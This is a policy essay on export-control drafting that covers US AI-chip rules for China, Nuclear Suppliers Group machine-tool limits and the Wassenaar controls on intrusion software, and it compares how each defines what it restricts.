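In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on exporting one class of chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports of Nvidia's H200, and of similar or less capable chips, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Each chip must have a total processing performance (a score combining a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.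 An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments, and the buyer must screen remote users. Sales to China may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, a condition that protects American customers and has little to do with how China might use the chips.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when officials do not start from a presumption of denial. By the same reasoning, its 2022 forecast of five extra applications a year under the end-use control on supercomputers and chip factories does not show that the control was narrow, because companies that expected a denial might not apply.

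The loosening applied only to exports from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company's data centre in another country still faced a presumption of denial for the same chip. For a time, exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence for such sites, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had stopped enforcing, had moved the older requirement to a different part of the regulations. On 31 May 2026, a year after announcing that it would not enforce the rule, BIS confirmed that the older requirement still applied, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

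Meanwhile, Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that freedom by attaching a licence requirement to the chips, without declaring remote computing to be an export. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At January's ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip, the threshold is about 570 chips. Morrison Foerster point out that the threshold applies across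 linked data centres, and that a later change of customers can trigger the licence requirement. Data centres already providing that much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to treat remote access more like physical shipments. Whether this is scope creep depends on what the chip controls are for. If their purpose is to keep chips out of China, the rule goes too far, because a remote customer never holds the chip and loses access as soon as the provider cuts it off. But if their purpose is to limit China's ability to train powerful models, a concern BIS had already raised in 2023, renting chips is nearly as good as owning them, because the customer can keep the models it trains.

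The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it excludes qualifying American companies. It also rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

Congress may go further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved three bills on exports to China, including the MATCH Act, into the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The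 Business Times, 2026) reported that criticism of Nvidia's compliance had strengthened support for the package. A day earlier, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that further restrictions on chip-making machines might have to wait. ASML, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of lithography machines.

### What the controls have achieved

By late 2026 Chinese companies could make fairly advanced chips but still struggled to make the machines that produce them. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using imported lithography machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's own immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the silicon, were not yet ready for production in October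 2026. This suggests that equipment is the tighter bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that the controls caused the lag, because lithography is so difficult that China might have lagged without them.

Chiu also argues that American and allied companies are speeding up China's progress by continuing to service equipment there, and that existing US rules offer a way to respond. If so, the next step should be to make better use of those rules.

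Stockpiling is a drawback of every announced control. BIS defended the immediate start of the 2022 rules by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Yet it gave companies about a month before most of the 2023 changes took effect, and until 31 December 2024 to comply with the memory and equipment controls it issued on 2 December. Even without a grace period, buyers can prepare for a rule they expect, and press reports in 2023 already predicted updates at least once a year.

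BIS is the best source on substitution, since it cited China's spending on domestic toolmakers as a reason for the December 2024 rules. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, but they did not start it, because by BIS's account Chinese leaders had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades.

Estimates of lost sales come mostly from people with a stake in the answer. In comments on the 2022 rules, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace basic American ones. Nvidia's accounts contain a firmer number, a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. The company took the charge after the government told it in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The charge measures the cost to one company of a sudden change, but not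 how much of the Chinese market American companies will lose permanently.

Allies have supported US controls only in part. BIS imposed the 2022 controls alone and promised to replace them if a multilateral group adopted controls of its own. Japan and the Netherlands, the main foreign sources of advanced chip-making equipment, introduced national controls in 2023. But protests from partners, allies and industry preceded the decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule.

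### Gaps found and gaps made

Supporters of the controls can point out that most of the steps addressed a real gap. Processors with slow connections could still train AI models in large numbers, Chinese-made processors still needed foreign memory, and a data centre in a third country could serve Chinese customers. Leaving any of these gaps open would have weakened the controls already in place.

Critics can reply that the controls created much of the demand for these routes. Nvidia would have had little reason to design slower chips for China without a limit to stay under. Chinese toolmakers gained customers when foreign machines became hard to buy, and BIS then cited their growth as grounds for more controls. The critics better explain why the list kept growing. The later steps were not necessarily mistakes, because a control that is easy to get around imposes costs and achieves little.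 But buyers will always look for new workarounds, and a government that treats each one as sufficient reason for another control has no point at which to stop.

### A stopping rule

A drafter could extend a control to the next item up the chain only if three conditions hold. First, even with the existing controls properly enforced, a forbidden user could still use the item to reach the result that the original control was meant to prevent. Second, withholding the item would cause a delay that the government is willing to estimate in advance. Third, no narrower wording would achieve much the same delay. The first condition's reference to the original result matters most, because nearly everything in an industrial economy helps to make some item already on a list.

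The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory passes, provided the government can supply the estimate. The 2022 rules were meant to keep China from obtaining advanced computing for military use and surveillance. An AI processor without fast memory spends much of its time waiting for data, but a Chinese company with domestic processors could still obtain advanced computing by buying the memory abroad. Only three companies, two South Korean and one American, made this memory in large quantities. Few ordinary products use it, so a performance limit can exempt the memory in phones and home computers. The estimate would depend on how long Chinese memory makers needed to catch up.

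The May 2025 letters on chip-design software fail, although they had some connection to the original purpose because Chinese engineers did use such software to design advanced processors. The United States already controlled the software for gate-all-around transistors, and its foreign direct product rules already restricted foreign factories from making advanced processors for Chinese customers. The letters therefore mainly added controls on software for chips that Chinese factories could make at home, most of them ordinary. BIS could have limited the requirement to designs beyond the thresholds it had set for factories in 2022, but it covered designers of ordinary chips across China. It then withdrew the letters within six weeks because of a trade deal, although what Chinese engineers could do with the software had not changed.

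## Setting a measurable limit: machine tools for centrifuges

A government that controls a kind of tool has to specify which models it means. An entry for "precise machine tools" would be too vague for exporters to apply, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) uses numerical limits for how accurately a machine positions its cutter, how many axes it can move together and how large a part it can take. For lathes, the main limit has been a positioning accuracy of 6 micrometres (µm), about a tenth of the width of a human hair, since the first dual-use list in 1992, although the set of lathes it covers has changed.

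### Why centrifuge makers and car makers buy the same machines

The published lists indicate what a centrifuge rotor needs, though they do not explain how centrifuges work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) cover mandrels for making rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 mm; a mandrel is the solid form over which a machine shapes a tube. Other entries cover equipment for straightening and balancing rotors. Errors in the machine that shapes a rotor carry over into the rotor.

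Car and aircraft makers need accurate parts too, such as engine shafts and turbine blades. A machine tool follows a program, so it can make a different part when someone loads a different program. A five-axis mill can tilt the part or the cutter as well as slide it. This lets it cut a curved surface from several sides without an operator reclamping the part, which is as useful for turbine blades as for nuclear parts.

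The list allows for some of this overlap by exempting machines that can make only gears, crankshafts or camshafts, cutting tools, or extruder worms (the screws that push material through a die). But a general-purpose grinder stays on the list even if a factory uses it for crankshafts, because it could grind other things.

The machine-tool entry is not specific to centrifuges either. In its 2026 account, published by the IAEA, the NSG describes the dual-use list as covering both fuel-cycle work and making weapons. The lists give the limits but not the reasons for them, so an outsider cannot tell which part requires 6 µm, or whether 8 µm would have been enough.

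### The limits in the 2023 text

The entry starts with machines that cut metal, ceramics or composites and can be fitted with an electronic controller that moves two or more axes together, so that the cutter follows a curve. This capability is judged by the maker's specifications, and shipping a machine without its controller does not exempt it.

The remaining limits depend on how the machine cuts. A lathe, which spins the part against a cutter, falls under the entry if it is more accurate than 6 µm along any straight-line axis and can turn parts more than 35 mm across. Machines that make small parts from bar stock are exempt if the bar is no thicker than 42 mm and the machine cannot take a chuck, a clamp that would let it hold other parts.

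A mill, which moves a spinning cutter over the part, is controlled if it meets any of three tests: it is more accurate than 6 µm on a straight-line axis, it has two or more rotary axes for curved cuts, or it can move five or more axes together. The same tests apply to grinders, but with an accuracy limit of 4 µm, and the entry exempts some small grinders that only take parts up to 150 mm. Machines that cut with electric sparks but don't use a wire are controlled if they have two or more rotary axes that work together.

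The entry therefore covers a typical five-axis mill even if it is much less accurate than 6 µm, because it has three straight-line axes and two rotary ones. Such a mill is exempt only if its x-axis travel is more than 2 m and its accuracy on that axis is worse than 30 µm.

Flow-forming machines can make a seamless tube without cutting, by pressing rollers against spinning metal so that it thins and lengthens over a mandrel. The NSG covers machines that have three or more rollers and can be fitted with computer control. The count includes rollers that only support the mandrel, so a machine with one working roller and two supporting rollers meets the roller threshold.

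The list also prescribes how to measure accuracy. The builder keeps the machine and the instruments at the same temperature for 12 hours, then moves one axis in steps along its whole travel at full speed while the other axes stay at mid-travel. The instruments must be at least four times as accurate as the machine. If the national authorities agree, a builder can measure five machines of a model and use the average for each axis instead of testing every machine it sells. If an uncontrolled model is within 2 µm of the accuracy limit, the builder should reconfirm the figure every eighteen months.

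### Control software and know-how

The software entry for machine tools covers programs specially designed or modified for developing, producing or using a listed machine, but for flow-forming machines it covers only programs for using them. The entry excludes part-programming software, which turns a design into commands for a machine but cannot run the machine itself. This exemption matters in practice because an engineering office can plan a part without owning a machine.

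A separate entry covers software that lets any electronic device control five or more axes at once, whether the software is exported alone or inside a controller. It exempts software that the maker designed to run a machine tool that is not on the list. The list also controls the know-how for this equipment and software.

Since 2019, a licence for a machine has also covered the minimum software the buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it, as the NSG's chair explained in a letter published by the IAEA. The licence also covers bug fixes that do not improve the machine's performance, but not source code. Without this exemption, a company could have needed a second licence to keep its machine working.

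The 1992 text, published by the IAEA, instead listed the controllers themselves and the circuit boards inside them. A controller for more than four axes needed a licence. So did one for fewer axes if it could take design files directly, correct the cutter's path from measurements made during the work, or accept extra boards that would add axes. The list even covered know-how for building interactive graphics into controllers and for adding expert systems to support shop-floor decisions.

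By March 1996, governments had removed nearly all of this, leaving only the software entries. The only reason they gave, in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1996), was "developments in nuclear-related technology". The change still made sense, because a list of controllers will always be out of date if software can turn many kinds of electronic device into one, and helping a shop floor make decisions has only a remote connection with bombs.

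### What changed after 1992

| Item | 1992 | 1996 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lathes | Better than 6 µm on a linear axis, unless one axis is 5 µm or worse; several other tests | Better than 6 µm on any linear axis, for parts over 35 mm across | As in 1996 |
| Mills | As for lathes, or two rotary axes | Better than 6 µm on any linear axis, or two rotary axes; some large mills exempt | Adds a test for five axes moving together |
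| Grinders | Better than 4 µm, or two rotary axes; several other tests | Better than 4 µm, or two rotary axes | Adds the five-axis test |
| Flow-forming machines | Two or more axes moving together | Three or more rollers | As in 1996 |
| Rotor mandrels | 75–400 mm | 75–400 mm | 75–650 mm |
| Controllers | Hardware and software | Software, mainly for five or more axes | As in 1996 |

Most of the 1996 changes relaxed the controls. The NSG dropped tests for how truly a spindle runs, along with entries for spindles, slideways, position sensors and diamond cutting inserts. It also dropped entries for machines that cut with water jets, lasers or electron beams.

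One change instead widened the controls, and it is easy to miss because the accuracy limit for lathes and mills stayed at 6 µm. The 1992 text included a note that this limit did not apply to a machine with an accuracy of 5 µm or worse along one linear axis. On a plain reading, a machine met the accuracy test only if every linear axis was better than 5 µm. The 1996 text omits the note, so a single linear axis better than 6 µm is enough.

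The flow-forming entry widened in some ways and narrowed in others between the 1992 and 1996 lists. It stopped covering two-roller machines with two coordinated axes and began covering three-roller machines with only one controlled axis.

The five-axis test, in place by the time of the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), closed a gap in the older wording, which could miss some newer machines called hexapods. These move the cutter on adjustable legs and can follow a five-axis path without any rotary axis. The wider range for mandrels is harder to assess. It was still 75 to 400 mm in 2016, and the 2023 text does not explain why it now goes to 650 mm. If a weapons programme had turned to larger rotors, the NSG was closing a gap here too, but exporters cannot check whether one had.

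The IAEA published a newer version on 21 April 2026, collecting three years of decisions. In a presentation the following month, the Nuclear Suppliers Group listed one change for 2025, to the temperature range and gases in an entry on turboexpanders, which are used at very low temperatures. An exporter would need to check the machine-tool entries in the 2026 text before relying on the 2023 figures.

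National rules may also lag behind the NSG's changes. Each government chooses whether to adopt them when the NSG announces them each year or when the IAEA publishes them every three years, and some take much longer. In August 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to carry out understandings that the NSG had reached in 2005, 2012 and 2013. During such delays, two members can apply different limits to the same machine.

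### How a change in measurement moves the limit

The simplest example of the problem is the entry for the thick glass windows used in radiation work. In 1992 it covered windows more than 0.3 m "on a side". By 1996 it covered windows with a viewing area above 0.09 square metres, which is 0.3 multiplied by 0.3. The two rules are the same for square windows. But a window of 0.25 by 0.4 m has an area of 0.1 square metres, so the later rule covers it, although one of its sides is too short for the earlier one. The drafters may have intended this, but they seem to have simply converted a length into an area.

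Something similar happened with machine tools. The 1996 text let builders use a "guaranteed" accuracy for each model instead of testing individual machines. By 2016 the NSG had replaced this with the average of five machines. Suppose the five measure 5.0, 5.4, 5.8, 6.2 and 6.6 µm on the same axis. A cautious builder would guarantee no better than 6.6 µm, which is above the 6 µm limit and keeps the model off the list. The average is 5.8 µm, which puts the same machines on the list under the same limit.

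The standard behind the test can change as well. The 2023 list refers to *Acceptance code for machine tools* (1988), published by ISO, the international standards body. ISO has withdrawn that edition, and the current one is *Test code for machine tools* (2014). A builder that tests to the current edition cannot assume that its result can be compared with the list's limit. If the NSG updated the reference and kept the 6 µm figure, any difference between the two methods would shift the effective limit. A machine that scored 5.8 µm on the old test and 6.2 µm on the new one would drop off the list, and a difference in the other direction would add machines. Staying with the old edition avoids this, but builders then have to keep using a withdrawn test for export licensing.

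For inspection machines, which check the dimensions of finished parts, the NSG did change the standard. In 1996 the limit for a 400 mm length was 1.65 µm, and for machines with three or more axes it is now 2.2 µm. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone which limit is stricter, because the old one applied to error along one axis and the new one applies to error in three dimensions. A drafter who changes a test should run both versions on the same set of machines and publish how many become controlled or stop being controlled.

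### Three invented machines

The first machine is a computer-controlled workshop lathe that turns parts up to 300 mm across. Its accuracy is 5.5 µm across the bed and 8 µm along it, its spindle does not meet the 1992 spindle tests, and it has no rotary axes for curved cuts. Under the 1992 text it needs no licence as a listed item, because although one axis is better than 6 µm, the other is worse than 5 µm, so the note exempts it. Under the 2023 text it is listed, because one axis better than 6 µm is enough.

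The other two are five-axis mills for large aircraft parts, each with two rotary axes and 2.5 m of travel along the x-axis. They differ only in their accuracy on that axis, which is 29 µm for one and 31 µm for the other. Their other linear axes are accurate to 20 µm. The 1992 text covers both mills because they have two rotary axes. The 2023 text covers the 29 µm mill but exempts the 31 µm one, which meets both conditions of the exemption for large mills. It would cover the 31 µm mill too if that mill's x-axis travel were shortened to 1.9 m.

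| Machine | 1992 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lathe, 5.5 and 8 µm | Not listed | Listed |
| Five-axis mill, 29 µm | Listed | Listed |
| Five-axis mill, 31 µm | Listed | Not listed |

The maker can ship its own five-axis control software with the exempt mill because it designed the software for an unlisted machine, but a general five-axis control program sold separately would be on the list. An exporter of the exempt mill would still have to check the other supplier groups' lists and the catch-all controls.

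The example also shows a gap in the eighteen-month check. The check applies only to mills with an axis at 8 µm or better, so it does not cover a mill whose status depends on the 30 µm limit. If the maker's production improved and the exempt mill began to measure 29 µm, the note would not require a new test.

### What a number does well and badly

A numerical limit lets a company classify a machine before quoting a price, and lets an official check the classification with instruments. Neither has to work out what a designer intended years earlier, as they may have to under the "specially designed" test. Numbers also make it easier to see when a control has expanded, because anyone can tell that 650 mm is more than 400 mm, whereas a broader reading of a phrase may never be published.

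However, the number is only a proxy for what the government cares about, which is the finished part. The accuracy test moves one axis at a time without cutting anything. A lathe measured at 5.9 µm needs a licence and one measured at 6.1 µm may not, although the two are almost equally useful to a weapons programme.

Sellers can design products to fit under a measurable limit, as Nvidia did with AI chips under successive US limits. This was lawful and to some extent expected, since a company has to design to some figure. It becomes a problem if the product still does what the control was meant to prevent. Measuring several properties makes such products harder to design. A mill with two rotary axes, for example, is controlled even if its accuracy is low. But each added test also catches more harmless machines.

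Upgrades after sale are also a problem, because officials measure the machine on the day it leaves. The 1992 list covered circuit boards and tilting tables that could raise a machine to the controlled level. The 1996 revision removed them, along with most other components. The NSG later had the same problem with frequency changers, the electrical devices that drive centrifuges. By 2016 the list covered software and digital keys specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of unlisted models. It has a matching entry for high-speed cameras. These entries target products built to perform better than their makers initially allow.

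The 2023 text is less clear for machine tools. The entry counts "all compensations available", meaning corrections for a machine's known errors, while the test procedure refers to those "to be exported with the machine". A correction package that the maker sells a year later might or might not count. A drafter can remove this doubt by stating that a machine's rating includes any upgrade its maker offers, but this would also add to the list some machines whose buyers never want the upgrade.

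The limits of 6 µm for lathes and mills and 4 µm for grinders did not change between 1992 and 2023, whereas limits on computer speed had to rise as ordinary computers improved. One argument for keeping the machine-tool limits fixed is that the accuracy a rotor needs does not depend on how many workshops can supply it. But as better machines become common, the same limits cover more harmless buyers and withhold less from a determined one. The published lists do not include the number of machines on sale that meet the limits, which would show how far this has gone.

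## Defining software by its purpose: the controls on hacking tools

Drafters can use accuracy to define which lathes are controlled, but hacking software has no comparable measure. A program's size and speed have little bearing on the harm it can cause, so drafters have to define it by its purpose. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried this in 2013 with an entry on "intrusion software". They rewrote parts of it in 2017, after security companies and researchers objected that it covered much of their ordinary work.

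### The spyware trade and the 2013 entry

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance equipment. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Campaigners also pressed the British government to restrict software that let foreign governments read people's messages and watch them through their webcams. Britain and France then negotiated the new controls. In July 2015 a leak from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed that its clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015), a joint submission by Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and four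 others.

A product like Hacking Team's has several parts. The spyware runs on the target's phone or computer. Other tools put it there, for example by tampering with a download. The customer sends commands to the spyware from a console and collects the stolen data on a server.

Under the entry, a program counted as intrusion software if its makers had specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It also had to either extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program would run instructions from outside. The definition explicitly excluded some products, including debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking one's own devices.

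The entry controlled equipment and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. Collin Anderson, a computer scientist who also signed the joint submission, applied this distinction to real products in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*. Hacking Team's spyware met the definition of intrusion software and so needed no licence, but its infection equipment, server and console needed one.

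The Wassenaar Arrangement's slides give two reasons for this design: every instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected device could become an export violation. A traveller might have broken the law by carrying an infected laptop across a border. Officials involved in the drafting also told the campaign group Privacy International that a control on malware would discourage researchers and antivirus companies from exchanging samples (*Export controls and the implications for security research tools*). Anderson saw a practical advantage, because spyware customers depend on the seller for updates and support, which lets the seller keep track of who is using the product.

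The controls therefore applied upstream of intrusion software, but not to the software itself. The item covering technology was the weak point, because a researcher could send intrusion software abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to write it.

### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its version of the controls for comment. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required an export licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond work for the US government. BIS stated that the entries included penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them, and counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers as controlled technology.

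Officials would by default have denied a license for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Many testing tools let the user add new attacks, and a tool that can run an attack on a known flaw can usually run one on an unknown flaw. Read literally, the policy could have blocked such tools because of a normal design feature.

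Some of the draft's breadth came from BIS rather than Wassenaar. The Wassenaar lists exempt software that anyone can buy or download and use without substantial help from the seller, but BIS withdrew the matching US exemption for the new items. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that tools for "jailbreaking" a phone (removing the manufacturer's restrictions) were therefore exempt under the international text but possibly controlled under the US draft.

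A company would also have needed a licence to send a testing tool to its own foreign office. BIS promised to treat most transfers to American subsidiaries favourably and expected to issue broad licences, but even a favourable review takes time, which a company under attack may not have. The deemed-export rule would also have required a licence to explain the tool to a foreign colleague in the same office. BIS asked companies how many such applications they would have to make, and admitted that it did not know what the rule's impact would be.

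Reports of software flaws caused the most confusion. BIS told researchers that its regulations did not cover published findings or material sent to a conference for publication. But EFF replied that many researchers report a flaw privately to the maker, which fixes it without publishing the details. A useful report often contains both a working demonstration of an attack and information on preparing an exploit for delivery. BIS said in one answer that researchers needed no licence to send the maker the demonstration, but in another that the information was controlled.

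The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021) later reported that many commenters found the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, thought they placed an unnecessary licensing burden on legitimate work, or feared that the technology control could cripple research. Supporters of the control also wanted changes. Their joint submission asked BIS to restore the exemption for public software, to authorise testing tools broadly for non-governmental users, and to limit the technology control to transfers for governments, armed forces or police.

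### The case that no rewording of exemptions would help

Four computer scientists criticized the international text before BIS published its draft. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued that the text's definition described basic software engineering operations and treated them as signs of bad intent.

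One of their examples was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's functions by rewriting its code in memory. Developers use it to find errors and patch security flaws, and malware authors use it to insert their own instructions. Another was BlackIce, an early personal firewall that installed itself by changing how Windows ran. They also described "hot-patching", which means repairing software that cannot be switched off. Many systems place programs at unpredictable memory addresses to frustrate attackers, so a hot-patching tool has to search memory for the right place, which arguably defeats a protective countermeasure.

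They argued that the named exclusions did not solve this, because the exclusions covered finished products while engineers build and exchange components. A debugger was exempt, but the part that interrupts a running program might not be if someone distributed it separately, without the screens and menus that make it recognisable as a debugger.

Their objection to the two-level design matters most for upstream controls in general. Programmers make progress by moving work from individual programs into libraries, compilers and other tools that do it automatically. An attack that a researcher writes by hand is intrusion software and needs no licence, but a program that produces such attacks falls under the control. Bratus and colleagues warned that this would hinder automatic exploit generation, in which a program searches other software for flaws and proves that a flaw is dangerous by building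 a working attack. Developers can use those proofs to decide what to fix first.

They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends out data it did not create and does so without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the system. This definition targets the harm more closely, because secret surveillance is of little use if the data never reaches anyone. They tested it on web shops, advertising, phone apps, whistle-blowing and research into browser fingerprinting, and concluded that it covered none of them.

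That conclusion was too generous. The proposal required permission to come through an interface that clearly names every recipient of the data, and a good deal of ordinary commercial software would fail that test. The proposal would also miss some harmful tools. A tool that only infects a phone sends nothing out, so a company could sell it separately from the spyware without falling under the definition. Software that plants false evidence on a dissident's computer would escape as well. Still, the proposed definition depended partly on whether the owner had agreed, unlike the 2013 definition.

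### Did the critics misread the text?

Defenders of the entry thought much of the alarm was mistaken. Anderson argued that the entry was narrowly tailored to professional surveillance systems, although he conceded that its definition was broader than those of neighbouring computer entries, which mostly use performance figures. Privacy International reported that the drafters had never intended to control legitimate research tools. It considered exploits, reports of flaws and jailbreaking software to be outside the control.

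The wording supports the defenders on several points. Critics often treated the definition as the list of controlled items, but intrusion software itself needed no licence. BlackIce is a poor example because changing how a program runs was not enough to meet the definition. The software also had to be designed to evade monitoring or defeat a protection, and a firewall normally does neither. Detours is a poor example for the same reason. Hot-patching is a better one because the tool has to get past a protection to work.

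The critics, however, read the text correctly on private reports of flaws. A detailed account of how to exploit a flaw is hard to distinguish from technology for developing intrusion software, and the exemption for public information does not help if nobody publishes the account. Anderson read the control as excluding private exploitation research, while BIS said it covered proprietary research. When careful readers disagree about such a common activity, the drafters' intentions do little to help someone decide whether to email a report.

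Privacy International itself was unsure about penetration-testing products, which are designed to deliver intrusion software because that is how they test a network. The exemption for public software would cover a free tool, but might not cover a commercial one sold with substantial support. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, traced the difficulty to an attempt to define a technical capability independently of intent. A tester and a spy may use the same code, but the tester has the network owner's permission.

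The defenders could also point to other countries' experience. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who served on the American delegation, wrote in The Hill in December 2017 that every other member had already put the 2013 controls into national law. This shows that governments could administer the controls, but they may have done so by choosing not to apply them fully. Privacy International had expected something like this, noting that licensing officials do not want pointless work and that prosecutors can decline a case. Researchers would then depend on the restraint of officials, who may later change their minds.

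### The 2017 changes

BIS did not proceed with its draft. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised to seek the removal of the intrusion software controls, but that December the other members would not agree even to narrower language. A year later the United States won changes that *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes as limited.

Members changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". The old wording could have covered a laboratory program built to exchange messages with captured malware. "Command and control" more closely describes a spyware operator's console. Members also excluded software that is limited to basic updates authorised by the system's owner or operator.

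The most important change was a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. The disclosure exemption covers finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it and analysing it with them, as long as the purpose is to fix it. The incident response exemption covers exchanging necessary information with those responsible for dealing with an attack. National authorities kept the right to check that exporters used the exemptions properly.

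Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools. This was too optimistic about tools, because the note exempts only technology. Members also left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, and Hinck doubted that the changes addressed complaints that it was too broad.

### The US licence exception

BIS finally put the controls into American law through a rule published in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which allows most exports of the listed items without an application.

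ACE does not cover embargoed or terrorism-listed destinations such as Iran. It also generally excludes government users in a longer list of countries, and private users in countries that include China, unless they are receiving the item to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies face looser limits for the hacking-tool items. Nobody may use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the item will be used on an information system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". BIS made the owner's consent a condition of the exception, although the definition still did not mention it. On its face, this condition prevents anyone from using ACE to sell covert spyware to a police force, even an ally's, because the owner of the phone has not agreed.

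The Bureau of Industry and Security also had to decide how to separate the product from the tool, a distinction that Bratus and colleagues had called unworkable. Some spyware also controls other spyware. According to the bureau's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), such a program counts as intrusion software and therefore stays outside this export control. That protects researchers who exchange complex samples, but it also gives spyware companies a reason to combine the two functions in one program.

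In the same answers, BIS explains that its regulations do not control services and that running testing software from a server in the United States is not an export. This is sensible for a security consultant, but it leaves another gap. A company that ran spyware from its own servers and sold only the results might not be exporting software either, although other laws could apply. The chip controls faced the same difficulty when Chinese companies rented computing power.

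### How the repair has worked

The 2021 rule drew only 12 comments. This is fair evidence that the new text removed the worst problems, though some of those who commented in 2015 may have lost interest. BIS recorded the remaining complaints in its final rule of May 2022. One company feared that it would have to check whether freelance researchers worked for a government before discussing a flaw with them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this, and kept the requirement. Others thought the exemptions too narrow because researchers also share methods to prevent future attacks, with no particular flaw to fix. BIS replied that much of this sharing was not controlled, and addressed the concern in guidance instead of changing the text.

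BIS forecast 170 new licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520. That figure covers 29.6 minutes of paperwork per application at $30 an hour, but leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply, which is the main burden of a complicated definition. One commenter called it a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure. The forecast of 170 is also unreliable. BIS based 120 on shipments under older and wider entries, and derived the other 50 from general figures for exports of telecommunications and computer services. The number of applications and refusals since 2022 would be a better guide.

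Evidence on whether the controls reduce abuse is weaker still. The European Union has listed intrusion software since 2015, but Hinck noted in 2018 that revelations about European sales to Middle Eastern dictators kept emerging. Some of those sales may have come before the listing, and others may have been licensed, since a listing only requires a government to decide whether to license each export. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), a scholarly review, concluded that framing multilateral controls on offensive security tools still posed many difficult problems.

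A companion entry from 2013 caused much less trouble, and BIS received far fewer comments on it. It covers systems that intercept traffic on a national or large regional internet network, search it for personal details and map people's relationships. A product must have all the listed features to be covered, so a firewall, which lacks several of them, is exempt. But Anderson found that the entry also missed "deep packet inspection" equipment, which examines the contents of internet traffic and had often caused controversy when companies sold it to repressive governments. The drafters accepted that gap because the same equipment is common in ordinary networks, which they did not want to control.

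### Testing a definition before publishing it

A drafter could anticipate most of these problems by listing harmless activities before writing the definition. The list should come from people who do the work, and each item should specify what is being transferred, to whom, in which country, and whether it is public. For example, an item could read "an engineer in Texas emails an unpublished exploit method to a software maker in Germany" rather than "security research", which is too vague to test.

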